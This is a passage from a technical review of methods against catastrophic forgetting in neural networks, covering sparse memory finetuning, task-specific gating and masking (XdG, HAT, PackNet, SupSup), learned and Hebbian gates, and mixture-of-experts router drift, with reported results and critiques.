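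Lin and colleagues also looked for the slots that a question shared with every paraphrase of its answer. They typically found 100 to 500, so a single fact is spread over many slots. But the model could learn some facts by training only 25 slots.

### Adding a memory to an existing model

Most language models have no such memory. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced some feedforward networks in Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small existing model, with new memory layers. They trained these on general instructions to repair the damage before teaching the model anything new. They also introduced a second way to score slots, based on Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions:

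$$\text{score}(i) = p(i)\,\log\frac{p(i)}{q(i)}$$

Here p(i) is the slot's share of reads in the current batch, and q(i) is its share in the background data. TF-IDF retained more when the model learned from trivia facts, while the KL score was better on a second set of questions.

The same team then compared two designs, one that replaces the feedforward networks with the memory and one that keeps them and adds the memory alongside. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, trained the model on 60,000 four-choice medical exam questions. They measured forgetting with trivia questions and perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures prediction error, and a value of 13 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens.

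| Method | Medical accuracy | Perplexity (lower is better) | Trivia accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 13.1 | 25.6% |
| Replaced networks, KL score | 35.4% | 16.6 | 17.9% |
| Added memory, KL score | 36.9% | 12.7 | 25.2% |
| Added memory, TF-IDF score | 34.6% | 12.8 | 25.5% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.5 | 19.3% |
| Full finetuning | 39.8% | 18.9 | 16.3% |

With the KL score, the added memory preserved both old abilities but gained less than half as much medical accuracy as full finetuning. With TF-IDF, it learned almost nothing, so its good retention means little. Gupta and colleagues did not measure how much LoRA had forgotten when it reached the same 2.5-point gain. Their results therefore show that the method can learn a little without much forgetting, but they do not confirm Lin and colleagues' finding that it forgets less for the same amount of learning.

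Sparse training could change about 44 million memory values over the whole run, while LoRA changed about 9 million parameters, so the number of trainable parameters does not explain why sparse training caused less forgetting. But each sparse step changed at most 1.4 million values, and these affect only inputs for which the model reads the same slots, whereas LoRA's matrices affect every input. Gupta and colleagues suggest that these more limited updates reduced forgetting, but they did not separate this effect from that of the earlier training on general instructions, which may also explain why perplexity improved slightly.

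Shared slots remained a problem when Gupta and colleagues let the model adjust how strongly the memory affected its output. With the KL score, medical accuracy rose to 37.8%, but trivia accuracy fell to 22.3%. With TF-IDF, medical accuracy was 36.9% and trivia accuracy was 24.5%. They suggest that the KL score repeatedly selects the most heavily read slots, some of which may also hold older facts.

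Like the fruit-fly model and Bricken's network, these language models learn on top of frozen features. Sparse finetuning leaves the keys and the original weights unchanged, so the model has to store new knowledge using the distinctions between inputs it has already learned. That may be enough for trivia, but Lin and colleagues did not test whether it also works for learning a new skill such as coding.

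## One sub-network per task, chosen by a known task label

Competition selects units based on the input, so similar inputs from two different tasks still change many of the same weights. If a task label is available, the network can use it to select the units instead, so two tasks can use different sub-networks even when their inputs are identical.

### Random gates

Masse, Grant and Freedman (2018), in *Alleviating Catastrophic Forgetting Using Context-Dependent Gating and Synaptic Stabilization*, chose each sub-network at random. Their method, context-dependent gating (XdG), multiplies the activity of a random 80% of the hidden units by 0. Each task has its own random selection, which stays the same during training and testing. As in a sparse layer, training leaves the weights of inactive units unchanged. Masse and colleagues also reset the optimiser between tasks, which prevents the stale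 momentum that caused problems in Bricken's sparse network.

They ran two long tests. One used 100 permuted MNIST tasks and a network with two hidden layers of 2,000 units. The other divided ImageNet, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, into 100 tasks of ten classes each. All the tasks in a test shared the same ten outputs, so in the ImageNet test each output stood for a different class in every task. The ImageNet network had image-processing layers that Masse and colleagues had trained on other photographs and frozen, and they gated only the two layers above. Average accuracies after all 100 tasks were:

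| Method | Permuted MNIST | ImageNet tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 19.1% | 10.5% |
| Gating alone | 61.4% | 28.1% |
| EWC alone | 70.8% | 11.6% |
| SI alone | 82.3% | 12.3% |
| EWC, with the task label as an extra input | 87.3% | 44.4% |
| SI, with the task label as an extra input | 89.6% | 42.7% |
| EWC and gating | 95.4% | 52.4% |
| SI and gating | 95.4% | 50.7% |

A network that learned a single permuted task scored 98.5%, and one that learned each ImageNet task without having to retain the others averaged 56.5%. Combining gating with weight protection therefore came close to these upper limits in both tests. Over 500 permuted tasks, SI with gating averaged 90.7%, compared with 54.9% for SI alone.

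*Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024), a review, concludes that gating alone is not competitive with methods like SI. That fits the results on the permuted digits, but on ImageNet gating alone beat both EWC and SI. Neither comparison is fair, because gating uses the task label and the basic versions of EWC and SI do not. The rows with the label as an extra input separate the effect of the label from the effect of gating. On the permuted digits, the label raised SI by 7.3 points, and replacing the extra input with gates added another 5.8. On ImageNet, the label accounted for about 30 of the 38 points gained.

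EWC without gating reached 54.9% on ImageNet when each task had its own output head, slightly more than EWC with gating reached when tasks shared outputs. Gating is therefore most useful when tasks must share outputs, or when there are too many tasks for weight protection alone to prevent forgetting.

Masse and colleagues also trained a recurrent network, whose hidden activity carries over from one moment to the next, on 20 tasks from neuroscience experiments. In one task the network had to respond in the direction of a moving stimulus, and in another, in the opposite direction. SI with gating averaged 98.2% accuracy, with no task below 92.9%. SI with the label as an extra input averaged 80.0%, and its lowest score on a task was 43.1%. When the network learned from rewards instead of correct answers, SI with gating averaged 96.4%. Masse and colleagues did not report results for gating alone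 on these tasks.

### Why random gates need weight protection

Random sub-networks overlap. A weight between the two hidden layers is used in a task only if the units at both ends are on, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Each later task therefore has a 96% chance of leaving a given weight unchanged, and the chance that it stays unchanged through m later tasks is $0.96^m$. A weight from an input to a hidden unit, or from a hidden unit to a shared output, has only one gated end, so its chance is $0.8^m$.

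| Later tasks | 9 | 24 | 49 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task's weights between hidden layers still untouched | 69% | 38% | 14% | 1.8% |
| First task's input and output weights still untouched | 13% | 0.5% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

A few changes to a weight do little harm. Gating alone still averaged 97.1% accuracy after ten tasks, even though later tasks had changed most of the first task's input weights. By the hundredth task, however, about four later tasks have used each of the first task's weights between the hidden layers, and about 20 have used each of its input and output weights.

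Switching off more units is only a partial solution. With 5% of units on, 78% of the first task's weights between the hidden layers would remain unchanged after 99 more tasks, but fewer than 1% of its input weights would. Each task would also have only 10,000 trainable weights between the hidden layers, instead of 160,000. When Masse and colleagues varied how many units were switched off in networks with SI, accuracy on the 100 permuted tasks peaked with 80% to 87% off.

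Weight protection covers the weights that tasks share, and gating keeps that protection from making new tasks hard to learn. SI adds to a weight's importance after every task, so in an ordinary network all the weights gradually become harder to change. With gating, a typical weight between the hidden layers takes part in only four tasks out of 100 and stays easy to change. During the hundredth task, the weights between the hidden layers moved a total distance of 8.54 with gating and 1.26 without it. When Masse and colleagues multiplied each weight's movement by its importance, the figures were 18 with gating and 110 without, so the gated network was learning more while disturbing important weights less.

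### Learning which units to use

Random gates give an easy task as many units as a hard one. Hard attention to the task (HAT), which Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, learns the gates along with the weights. Each hidden unit has a trainable number e for each task, and its gate is

$$a = \sigma(s\,e)$$

where σ is the sigmoid function and s controls how sharply the gate switches. During each pass through the data, s rises from almost 0 to a high value, usually 400. At first every gate is close to 0.5, so gradients reach all the units. By the end, a unit with e = 0.02 has a gate of 0.9997, and one with e = −0.02 has a gate of 0.0003.

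HAT also keeps, for each unit, the highest gate value that any task so far has given it, $a^{\leq t}$. In later tasks it scales the gradient of the weight from unit j to unit i:

$$g'_{ij} = \left[1 - \min\left(a_i^{\leq t},\, a_j^{\leq t}\right)\right] g_{ij}$$

HAT freezes the weight from unit j to unit i only if earlier tasks have used both units. This protects those tasks because a task that had either unit off doesn't depend on the weight. If j is off, nothing travels along the weight, and if i is off, its gate blocks whatever arrives. The rule freezes slightly more than necessary. If one task used j but not i, and another used i but not j, neither uses the weight, but HAT freezes it anyway.

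The loss penalizes a task only for using units that no earlier task has used. HAT stores one number per hidden unit for each task. Serrà and colleagues' main network had 7.1 million weights, and each task added 4,544 of these numbers and an output head.

Serrà and colleagues trained networks on eight image datasets in ten random orders. They scored each method on a scale where 0 matches a network trained on all the tasks together and −1 matches guessing. HAT scored −0.06, progressive neural networks −0.11, EWC −0.25 and a plain network −0.66. Progressive networks cannot forget, because they add a new column of layers for each task and freeze the old ones. They still scored below 0 because all the methods had the same total number of weights, which left each column too small to learn its task well.

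On 100 permuted MNIST tasks, Masse and colleagues found that HAT averaged 93.0% accuracy, compared with 95.8% for random gates with SI. They ran HAT with mostly default settings, so better tuning might narrow the gap. Capacity may also explain part of the gap, because HAT freezes old weights almost completely, while SI lets them move a little.

### Pruning and freezing

PackNet works on individual weights and decides which to keep after training. Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, started with a large image network trained on ImageNet, then repeated four steps:

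1. Train all the free weights on the current task.
2. Set the smallest 50% or 75% of them to zero in each layer.
3. Retrain the remaining ones briefly to recover the lost accuracy.
4. Freeze those weights and release the zeroed ones for the next task.

A new task uses the frozen weights of every earlier task as well as its own. At test time, the system uses the task label to switch off all weights added after that task. It therefore needs to store only the number of the task that first used each weight, which takes 2 bits per weight for four tasks. A weight usually takes 32 bits, so storing the task numbers adds a sixteenth to the size of the network.

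Mallya and Lazebnik added three tasks that require fine distinctions, recognising species of birds, models of cars and types of flowers. The table gives error rates, averaged over different orders, with 75% of the weights released each time:

| | New output layer only | PackNet | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.4% | 30.9% | 28.4% |
| Birds | 36.8% | 25.0% | 22.6% |
| Cars | 56.4% | 15.8% | 14.0% |
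| Flowers | 20.5% | 9.8% | 8.7% |
| Total size | 562 MB | 595 MB | 2,173 MB |

PackNet comes within about 2.5 points of the separate networks on every task while using just over a quarter of their storage. The initial pruning increases ImageNet errors, but adding more tasks does not increase them further.

### Masks over a random network

*Supermasks in Superposition* (Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) introduced SupSup, a method that gives every weight in a network the same size and a random sign, then freezes the weights so that new training cannot overwrite them. For each task, SupSup learns only a mask, which selects the connections to keep. In the version that controls the size of each mask, every connection has a trainable score, and the mask keeps the highest-scoring connections, up to a fixed percentage. This works because a large random network contains so many possible sub-networks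 that some perform well on almost any task.

A computer can regenerate the random weights from a single number, the seed, so SupSup stores little besides the masks. Wortsman and colleagues divided ImageNet into 100 tasks of ten classes. With its largest masks, SupSup reached 89.6% accuracy using 195 MB, or about 2 MB per task. One hundred separate networks reached 92.6% using 10,223 MB. With its smallest masks, SupSup reached 86.4% using 65.5 MB, less than the 102 MB needed to store one ordinary network of this type.

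### Capacity

Freezing weights protects old tasks but leaves fewer free weights for new ones. PackNet's free weights fell from 67 million after ImageNet to about 50 million after one more task and 37 million after two. Its error rate on the cars task was 16.0% when that task was added first, 18.3% when it was added second and 19.9% when it was added third. Later tasks had more frozen weights to reuse, but this did not make up for having fewer free weights to train. Mallya and Lazebnik suggest adding the hardest or least related task first, which requires knowing the tasks in advance.

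HAT can run out of free weights more abruptly. In *AdaHAT*, Wang, Bo and colleagues (2026) trained it on permuted MNIST with hidden layers of only 256, 100 and 64 units. By about the eighth task, HAT had frozen almost all of the weights, and average accuracy then dropped sharply. After 20 tasks, backward transfer was −0.1 points, so HAT had forgotten almost nothing. But accuracy on tasks after the first, when first learned, was 31 points below that of networks trained on one task each, and average accuracy after all 20 tasks was 67.6%. Wang and colleagues also penalized HAT less for claiming units than Serrà and colleagues had on this benchmark, so it probably ran out of free weights sooner.

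AdaHAT, their alternative, lets frozen weights move slightly. It multiplies each gradient by

$$\frac{r}{n + r}$$

where n reflects how many earlier tasks used the weight, and r rises from about $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ as free capacity runs out. Average accuracy after 20 tasks rose to 79.9%. Forgetting increased to 14.7 points, but the shortfall on new tasks shrank to 2.5. The weights probably moved more than these tiny factors suggest, because Wang and colleagues trained with Adam, which enlarges small gradients.

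In Wang and colleagues' other test, on 20 tasks made from CIFAR-100, HAT lost an average of 46 points on earlier tasks, although its masks should have prevented this. They do not explain the loss. One possible cause is a component that all tasks share and the masks do not cover, such as the layers that normalise activity. Mallya and Lazebnik froze those layers after the first task.

SupSup can reuse the same weights for every task, but it must store a new mask for each one. Wortsman and colleagues also tried storing the masks in a Hopfield network, a memory of fixed size in which each stored pattern is a stable state. Using masks recovered from this memory, SupSup averaged 97.4% accuracy on Split MNIST. Split MNIST needs only five masks, so the test does not show how many the memory could hold.

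### Transfer between tasks

Complete isolation prevents one task from helping another. XdG draws its gates at random, so two similar tasks share no more units than two unrelated ones, and Masse and colleagues say it probably does not support transfer. *ImpressLearn* (2022) likewise argues that SupSup's masks cannot share knowledge because they do not interfere with one another. ImpressLearn instead reuses the masks of earlier tasks to help solve new ones.

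SupSup can reuse what it learned on earlier tasks by starting each new mask from the average of the earlier ones. When Wortsman and colleagues did this on CIFAR-100, divided into 20 tasks, accuracy rose from 89.6% to 91.7% and training took less time. Using a separate network for each task gave 91.6% accuracy but required 90 MB of storage, compared with 2.5 MB for SupSup. All 20 tasks came from one dataset, so an average mask may be less useful when tasks have little in common.

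PackNet and HAT allow transfer in one direction, since new tasks can use old weights but cannot improve them. *Continual Learning of Dynamical Systems in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Hashemi, Durstewitz and Koppe, 2026) applies this principle to networks that learn to reproduce time series. Given a starting point, such a network runs by itself for many steps, so even a small change to its weights can completely alter the result.

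In their method, every unused unit begins a task with its gate almost fully open, and a penalty closes the gates of units that contribute little. Units whose gates end above 0.5 become permanent, and the method resets the others for later tasks. New units can receive signals from old ones, but connections from new units to old ones stay at zero, so all the learned systems can run at once, each with its own outputs. There was no forgetting in their tests, and transfer helped more when the tasks had similar dynamics.

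Mallya and Lazebnik had tried a similar one-way arrangement in image networks by pruning whole units instead of individual weights. They could remove only about 30% of the units without losing too much accuracy, and most of these were in the layers nearest the output. When they added bird classification as a second task, the error rate was 35.7%, compared with 24.2% when they pruned individual weights.

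Frozen weights also prevent positive backward transfer, in which learning a new task improves performance on an old one. *Continual Learning of Achieving Forgetting-free and Positive Knowledge Transfer* (2026) aims for transfer in both directions. It uses task masks, which can include old weights, and restricts how weights change.

### Working without the label

The main objection to all these methods is that they need the task label at test time. Van de Ven and colleagues note that using them in domain- or class-incremental learning requires a separate way to identify the task, and that identifying it has proved difficult.

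Wortsman and colleagues propose inferring the label from the network's confidence. The correct mask should produce a confident answer, and the others should be less certain. Entropy measures this uncertainty:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Suppose a network has two possible answers. A mask that gives them probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 has an entropy of 0.10, while one that gives 0.6 and 0.4 has an entropy of 0.67, so the system would choose the first mask.

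Testing every mask separately would be slow with thousands of tasks. SupSup instead blends all the masks in equal shares, runs the input through the blend once, and calculates how the entropy would change if each mask's share rose slightly. It picks the mask that would reduce entropy fastest. With this shortcut, SupSup learned 2,500 permuted MNIST tasks. It averaged 93.5% when it had to infer the task from a single image, compared with 94.7% for separately trained networks.

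Inferring the task from an image is unusually easy on permuted MNIST. The edges of the original images are almost always black, and each permutation moves those pixels to different positions, so a single image contains strong evidence about its task. Serrà and colleagues warn that the near-zero pixels can also make it easier to keep the tasks' important weights apart, which favours some methods. Wortsman and colleagues tried a harder version with 36 tasks, each rotating the digits by another 10 degrees. SupSup reached 96.1%, but it used batches of 128 images known to come from the same task, and it eliminated half of the remaining masks at each step instead of choosing one immediately.

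The inference also depended on giving the network many more outputs than it had classes. On ten digits, one version of SupSup averaged 96% after 250 permuted tasks with 200 outputs, but 57% with 25. Training keeps the spare outputs low when a mask receives data from its own task, so high values indicate unfamiliar data.

Choosing the mask with the lowest entropy fails when a wrong mask gives a confident answer. If the wrong mask in the two-answer example gave probabilities of 0.995 and 0.005, its entropy would be only 0.03, and the system would choose it over the correct one. Wortsman and colleagues acknowledge this failure and say they also ran into limits on harder and more varied tasks. *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023) addresses this by training each HAT or SupSup sub-network to detect inputs from outside its own task, which removes the need for a label at test time.

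## Gates computed from the input or the context

A network that computes its own gates does not need a task label at test time, but it does need a rule for setting the gates from each input or from a context signal that accompanies it. A rule fixed in advance cannot adapt to data its designers did not expect, and new training can overwrite a rule that the network learns.

### Fixed gates from random hyperplanes

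Veness, Lattimore and colleagues (2019), in *Gated Linear Networks*, used gates that never learn. Every neuron in their networks predicts the final answer itself, as the probability that a yes-or-no question has the answer yes. It converts the probabilities from the layer below into log-odds, adds them up using its weights, and converts the total back into a probability:

$$p = \sigma\big(w_c \cdot \text{logit}(p_{\text{below}})\big), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

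The subscript c marks the gate. Each neuron stores several weight vectors and uses only one at a time. The choice depends on which side of a few random hyperplanes the original input falls, where a hyperplane is a flat boundary that cuts the input space in two. Six hyperplanes allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations of sides, so the neuron has 64 weight vectors.

After each example, with a correct answer t of 0 or 1, only the chosen vector changes:

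$$\Delta w_c = -\eta\,(p - t)\,\text{logit}(p_{\text{below}})$$

The rule is local because each neuron learns from its own error, without backpropagation. The weight change is again the error multiplied by incoming activity, so two inputs can still interfere. Within a neuron, this happens only when both inputs select the same weight vector.

Similar inputs tend to select the same vectors. If a hyperplane passes through the origin in a random direction, two inputs separated by θ degrees fall on the same side with probability 1 − θ/180. The chance that they fall on the same side of all six hyperplanes is about 33% at 30 degrees, 9% at 60 degrees and 1.6% at 90 degrees. Veness and colleagues also shifted each hyperplane by a random amount, which alters these figures somewhat.

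Ten gated networks, one for each digit, were trained on eight permuted MNIST tasks in sequence. With a single pass through each task, they learned new tasks and retained old ones better than EWC. EWC did better than the gated networks when it had ten passes per task. Unlike the gated networks, EWC needs to know when the task changes.

Veness and colleagues gave the gated and ordinary networks the same number of neurons, but not the same number of weights. With 64 weight vectors per neuron, the gated networks stored roughly 50 million weights, while the ordinary network had about one million. Some of the gated networks' better retention may therefore have come from the extra weights.

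Permuted MNIST also suits fixed hyperplanes, because shuffling the pixels moves each task's images far from those of the other tasks. If two tasks used the same images with different labels, every neuron would select the same weight vectors for both, and learning the second task would overwrite the first. Adding more hyperplanes would not prevent this.

Sezener and colleagues introduced dendritic gated networks in 2021. These apply a similar idea to a model of dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals. *Avoiding Catastrophe* (Iyer, Grewal and colleagues, 2022) describes the dendrites as binary classifiers that gate each neuron according to context. Their weights are random and fixed, so these gates cannot learn either. Sezener and colleagues tested the networks on up to ten permuted MNIST tasks.

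### Active dendrites

Iyer and colleagues, most of them at the company Numenta, wanted dendrites that could learn. The most common type of neuron in the neocortex, the pyramidal neuron, receives most of its inputs far from the cell body. A group of these inputs on one stretch of dendrite can make the neuron more likely to fire without making it fire directly. In the artificial version, each unit has several such segments, and each segment has its own weights, $u_j$. The segments receive a context vector, c, while the unit itself receives the ordinary input, x:

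$$\hat{y} = (w \cdot x + b)\;\sigma\!\left(\max_j\, u_j \cdot c\right)$$

The segment that responds most strongly sets the gate. In practice, choosing the response with the largest absolute value and keeping its sign worked best. The layer then keeps only its k most active units.

Suppose two units receive ordinary inputs of 1.0 and 0.8, and only one can win. In context A their segments respond with 3 and −3, so the gates are 0.95 and 0.05, the activities become 0.95 and 0.04, and the first unit wins. In context B the responses are reversed, so the activities become 0.05 and 0.76, and the second unit wins with the same input. Training changes the ordinary weights of the winners only, and among each winner's segments it changes only the one that set the gate.

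On permuted MNIST, Iyer and colleagues derived the context from the images. They averaged each task's training images to make a prototype. At test time, the system used the prototype closest to the image as the context, so competition between prototypes replaced the task label. In one version, the system received task labels during training. In the other, it used a statistical test to compare each new batch with earlier data, and created a new prototype if the two differed enough.

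| Method | 10 tasks | 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Active dendrites, task known during training | 94.6% | 81.4% |
| Active dendrites, task detected during training | 94.3% | 76.9% |
| Active dendrites with SI, task known during training | 97.2% | 91.6% |

Masse's random gates, used alone, were slightly more accurate than active dendrites after ten tasks but 20 percentage points less accurate after 100, even though they were given the task label at test time. Synaptic intelligence (SI) without gates was about as accurate on 100 tasks as active dendrites alone. Combining SI with either active dendrites or random gates works better than using SI or that gating method alone.

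Using only the dendrites or only the sparse activity gave better accuracy than guessing, but much worse accuracy than using both. Increasing the number of active units reduced accuracy sharply, and adding segments to each unit raised it only slightly.

The number of segments is also the main drawback. Iyer and colleagues gave each unit as many segments as there were tasks, so they had to know the number of tasks in advance. For 100 tasks, two layers of 2,048 units and a context of 784 pixels, this requires about 320 million dendritic weights, compared with fewer than 6 million ordinary ones. The nearest average image identifies the task well partly because the tasks in permuted MNIST are easy to tell apart, which also helped SupSup. Tasks with similar images would have similar averages, making them harder to distinguish.

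Iyer and colleagues also trained their network to control a simulated robot arm in ten tasks, such as opening a drawer and pushing an object. It succeeded in 87.5% of attempts, compared with 76.6% for an ordinary network that received the same information. The context was the task label, and training mixed all ten tasks, so the result concerns interference between tasks learned together rather than forgetting.

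### Training the gates in advance

Gates can also be trained beforehand specifically to prevent forgetting, then frozen. Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues did this in *Learning to Continually Learn* (2020) with a method called ANML, which uses two networks. A prediction network classifies an image, and a gating network takes the same image as input and multiplies each of the prediction network's features by a number between 0 and 1 before the features reach the final layer.

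The training is a form of meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts a network so that it will learn better later. Beaulieu and colleagues used 963 of the handwritten characters in Omniglot and repeated the following steps 20,000 times:

1. Copy the prediction network and train the copy on 20 images of a single character, one at a time.
2. Measure its error on those images and on 64 others drawn at random from all 963 characters.
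3. Work out how this error depends on the gating network and on the prediction network's starting weights, by backpropagating through all 20 training steps.
4. Adjust both to reduce the error.

The random images make forgetting part of the error, so a gating network scores worse if it lets learning the new character interfere with memory of the others.

For the test, Beaulieu and colleagues froze everything except the prediction network's final layer. They then presented up to 600 new characters in sequence, with 15 images of each, in a single pass. They mainly compared their method with OML, an earlier method with the same kind of meta-learning but no gating network. They also shuffled the 600 characters to see how well each method would do if forgetting were not a problem. The shuffled scores for OML below are calculated from the relative losses they report.

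| Method | In sequence | Shuffled | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANML | 63.8% | 71% | 10% |
| OML | 18.2% | about 61% | 70% |
| OML, training only the final layer | 44.2% | about 61% | 27% |

ANML lost far less accuracy than OML when the characters came in sequence. It also did better on shuffled data, so forgetting does not explain its whole lead. About half of its 20-point lead over the stronger version of OML remains when the data is shuffled.

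The gates reduced the average share of active features from 53% to 6%, although training did not reward sparsity directly. OML forgot more even though only 4% of its features were active, so Beaulieu and colleagues conclude that sparse activity alone is not enough to prevent forgetting. Every feature in the gated network was active for at least one character, so it had none of the dead units that weakened Bricken's sparse layer.

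ANML's gating network cannot forget during the test sequence, because its weights are fixed before the sequence begins. But the hardest part of the learning therefore happens beforehand, with unrestricted access to hundreds of characters similar to those in the test. If the later data were photographs, the gating network would have to sort them using distinctions it had learned from handwriting.

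### Gates that keep learning

Tilley, Miller and Freedman (2023), in *Artificial Neuronal Ensembles with Learned Context Dependent Gating*, let the gates continue to learn throughout the sequence. Their method replaces the random gates of XdG with small networks that compute the gates from the input. Three additional terms in the loss control them. If g(d) is the list of N gate values for input d, each term compares an overlap with a target:

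| Term | What it compares | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | g(d) · g(d) / N | 0.2 |
| Change | Gates for an old task's input and for the new input | 0 |
| Keep | Gates for an old task's input, now and when the task was learned | 0.3 |

Suppose a layer has ten units and the old task opened the gates of two. The overlap of this pattern with itself is 2/10, which is the sparsity target. The change term pushes the new task towards two other units. The keep term has a target of 0.3, but two open gates can reach only 0.2, so it always pulls the old task's gates towards their original pattern.

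Tilley and colleagues combined this kind of gating with EWC and trained a network on 50 permuted MNIST tasks. The network averaged 96% accuracy without a task label at test time. Random gates with EWC averaged 97% with the label, and EWC alone averaged 72%.

The change and keep terms both require inputs from every earlier task, so the method stores old images, without their labels, and replays them to the gating networks. EWC by itself stored no images, and part of its 24-point disadvantage may come from lacking them. A fairer comparison would be with a replay method that uses the same images. The loss also gains new terms with every task, and training requires marked task boundaries.

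Learned gates can share units between related tasks, which random gates do only by chance. When Tilley and colleagues rotated the digits by a different angle for each task, similar angles produced similar gates, even though the change term pushed all the tasks apart. Sharing units could help one task benefit from another, but they did not measure transfer directly. The first task was an exception. Its gates never settled near 0 or 1, and it had the lowest accuracy throughout training.

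### Routing in mixtures of experts

Large language models use learned gates on a much bigger scale. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many feedforward networks, called experts, and a small router chooses which of them process each token. The router gives expert i a score of $r_i \cdot x$, keeps the k highest scores and uses softmax to turn them into shares, $g_i$. The output is

$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

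where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert i. The other experts do no work and receive no gradient for that token. Beaulieu and colleagues note that earlier work on such layers aimed at capacity and efficiency, with little attention to forgetting. But the layer could also protect old knowledge, provided that old inputs continue to reach the experts that learned them.

A small example shows how that condition can fail. Suppose a router with weights $r_1 = (1, 0)$ and $r_2 = (0, 1)$ chooses one of two experts. An old input is (0.8, 0.6) and a new one is (0.6, 0.8). Training on the new input strengthens the router's preference for expert 2 by adding 0.3 times that input to $r_2$, which becomes (0.18, 1.24).

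| | Score of expert 1 | Score of expert 2 | Expert chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old input, before | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1 |
| New input, before | 0.60 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Old input, after | 0.80 | 0.89 | 2 |

Expert 1 has not changed and still holds what it learned about the old input, but the network forgets because the router now sends that input to expert 2. This is called router drift. Freezing the router would prevent it as long as the layers below also stayed fixed, since otherwise the router's input x could change. Lin and colleagues did something similar in sparse memory finetuning, where the keys that select memory slots do not change.

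A router frozen too early has not yet learned which experts suit which inputs. In 2024 Hongbo Li and colleagues analysed when to freeze it for a sequence of linear regression tasks. They proved that experts can specialise in different tasks while the router learns to choose among them, but that for the system to converge, the router must stop updating after enough rounds of training. Training without new tasks does not need this cut-off. With more experts, the router must train for longer before it can stop, so a larger mixture does not necessarily perform better.

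Large models may be less fragile than the small example suggests. In 2025 Benjamin Thérien and colleagues took mixture-of-experts language models with more than two billion parameters and continued pretraining them on new data. They found the models surprisingly robust to the change, even without replay. However, training on large, varied text datasets is a mild test, and a narrow task could push many tokens towards the same few experts.

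### Hebbian gates and the human cost of mixed practice

A network can also learn its gates with a Hebbian rule. Flesch, Nagy and colleagues used such a rule in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (2023) to explain why people and neural networks respond in opposite ways to the order of training.

The human data came from an experiment that some of the same researchers had published in 2018. Volunteers saw pictures of trees and decided whether to plant each one in a north or a south garden. The trees had five levels of leafiness and five levels of branchiness. Only leafiness affected the reward in the north garden, and only branchiness in the south, which the volunteers had to learn from the rewards. One group practised in blocks, with 200 trials in one garden and then 200 in the other. Another group practised with the gardens randomly mixed. Both groups then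 took a mixed test without feedback, and the group that had practised in blocks did better.

Small images of a blurred spot replaced the trees as the model's input. The spot's horizontal position mattered in one task and its vertical position in the other. The network had 100 hidden units and two task units that indicated the current task. With ordinary gradient descent, it learned both tasks perfectly when their trials were mixed, but when it was trained on one task after the other, it applied the second task's rule to both.

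A network trained on two tasks in separate blocks forgot the first task even though it received a task label. The label never changes during a block, so the network can solve the task without using it. When the tasks were mixed during training, the network needed the label, and gradient descent produced gates that had not been built in. The weights from the two task units to a hidden unit took opposite signs, which switched the hidden unit on in one task and off in the other. When Flesch and colleagues set such weights by hand, the network no longer forgot the first task after training in blocks.

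To let the network learn these weights, they added a Hebbian step after each step of gradient descent. It applies Oja's rule, the self-limiting form of Hebb's, to the weights from the task units. Here x is the task signal and y is the hidden unit's total input before negative values become zero. Suppose the first task has left a hidden unit with task weights of (1, 0), and the image adds 0.4 to its input. Three things then happen:

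1. During the first task, the signal is (1, 0), so the unit's total input is 1.4 and it is active.
2. When the second task begins, the signal becomes (−0.5, 0.5). The total input is −0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1, so the unit switches off and gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged.
3. The Hebbian step still applies. With y = −0.1, it changes the task weights by η × (0.04, −0.05), which makes the unit even less likely to respond during the second task.

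The gate therefore strengthens itself while the second task continues. It depends heavily on how the task signal is encoded. If the second task's signal were (0, 1), without the negative value that in effect marks the first task as over, the total input in this example would be 0.4 and the unit would stay on.

With the Hebbian step, performance on the first task stayed at its maximum after training on the second. But the balance between the two kinds of learning needed careful tuning, and the network forgot more as the blocks grew longer. With blocks twice the original length, it still did better than a network without the Hebbian step.

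This explains how blocked practice can succeed, but not why mixed practice should be harder for people. For that, Flesch and colleagues made the task signal "sluggish", so that part of it carries over from earlier trials:

$$\bar{x}_t = (1-\alpha)\,x_t + \alpha\,\bar{x}_{t-1}$$

If α is 0.8 and the two tasks strictly alternate, the signal settles at 0.56 for the current task and 0.44 for the other, so it barely distinguishes them. In a long block, the current task's signal approaches 1. With mixed training and a high α, the network stopped using the task signal and learned a single diagonal boundary for both tasks, which meant planting trees that were leafy and branchy overall. This rule gives the right answer when both gardens require the same decision, but often the wrong one when the correct decisions differ.

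People made the same kind of mistake. The researchers trained 50 networks on each schedule, with 200 trials per task as in the human experiment, and compared the pattern of errors:

| | People | Ordinary network | Sluggish Hebbian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate after | Blocks | Mixed practice | Blocks |
| Larger advantage on trees with the same answer in both gardens after | Mixed practice | Blocks | Mixed practice |
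| Larger error in the angle of the boundary after | Mixed practice | Blocks | Mixed practice |
| More random errors after | No significant difference | No significant difference | Mixed practice |

The model reproduces the main human effects, and the ordinary network reverses them. The model does not match people in the last row, where they made about as many random errors on either schedule. The fit is weaker evidence than a prediction would be, because Flesch and colleagues chose the amounts of sluggishness and random noise that best matched the human choices. They also tuned the learning rates separately for each schedule, and the Hebbian rate was eight times as high for blocked practice as for mixed practice.

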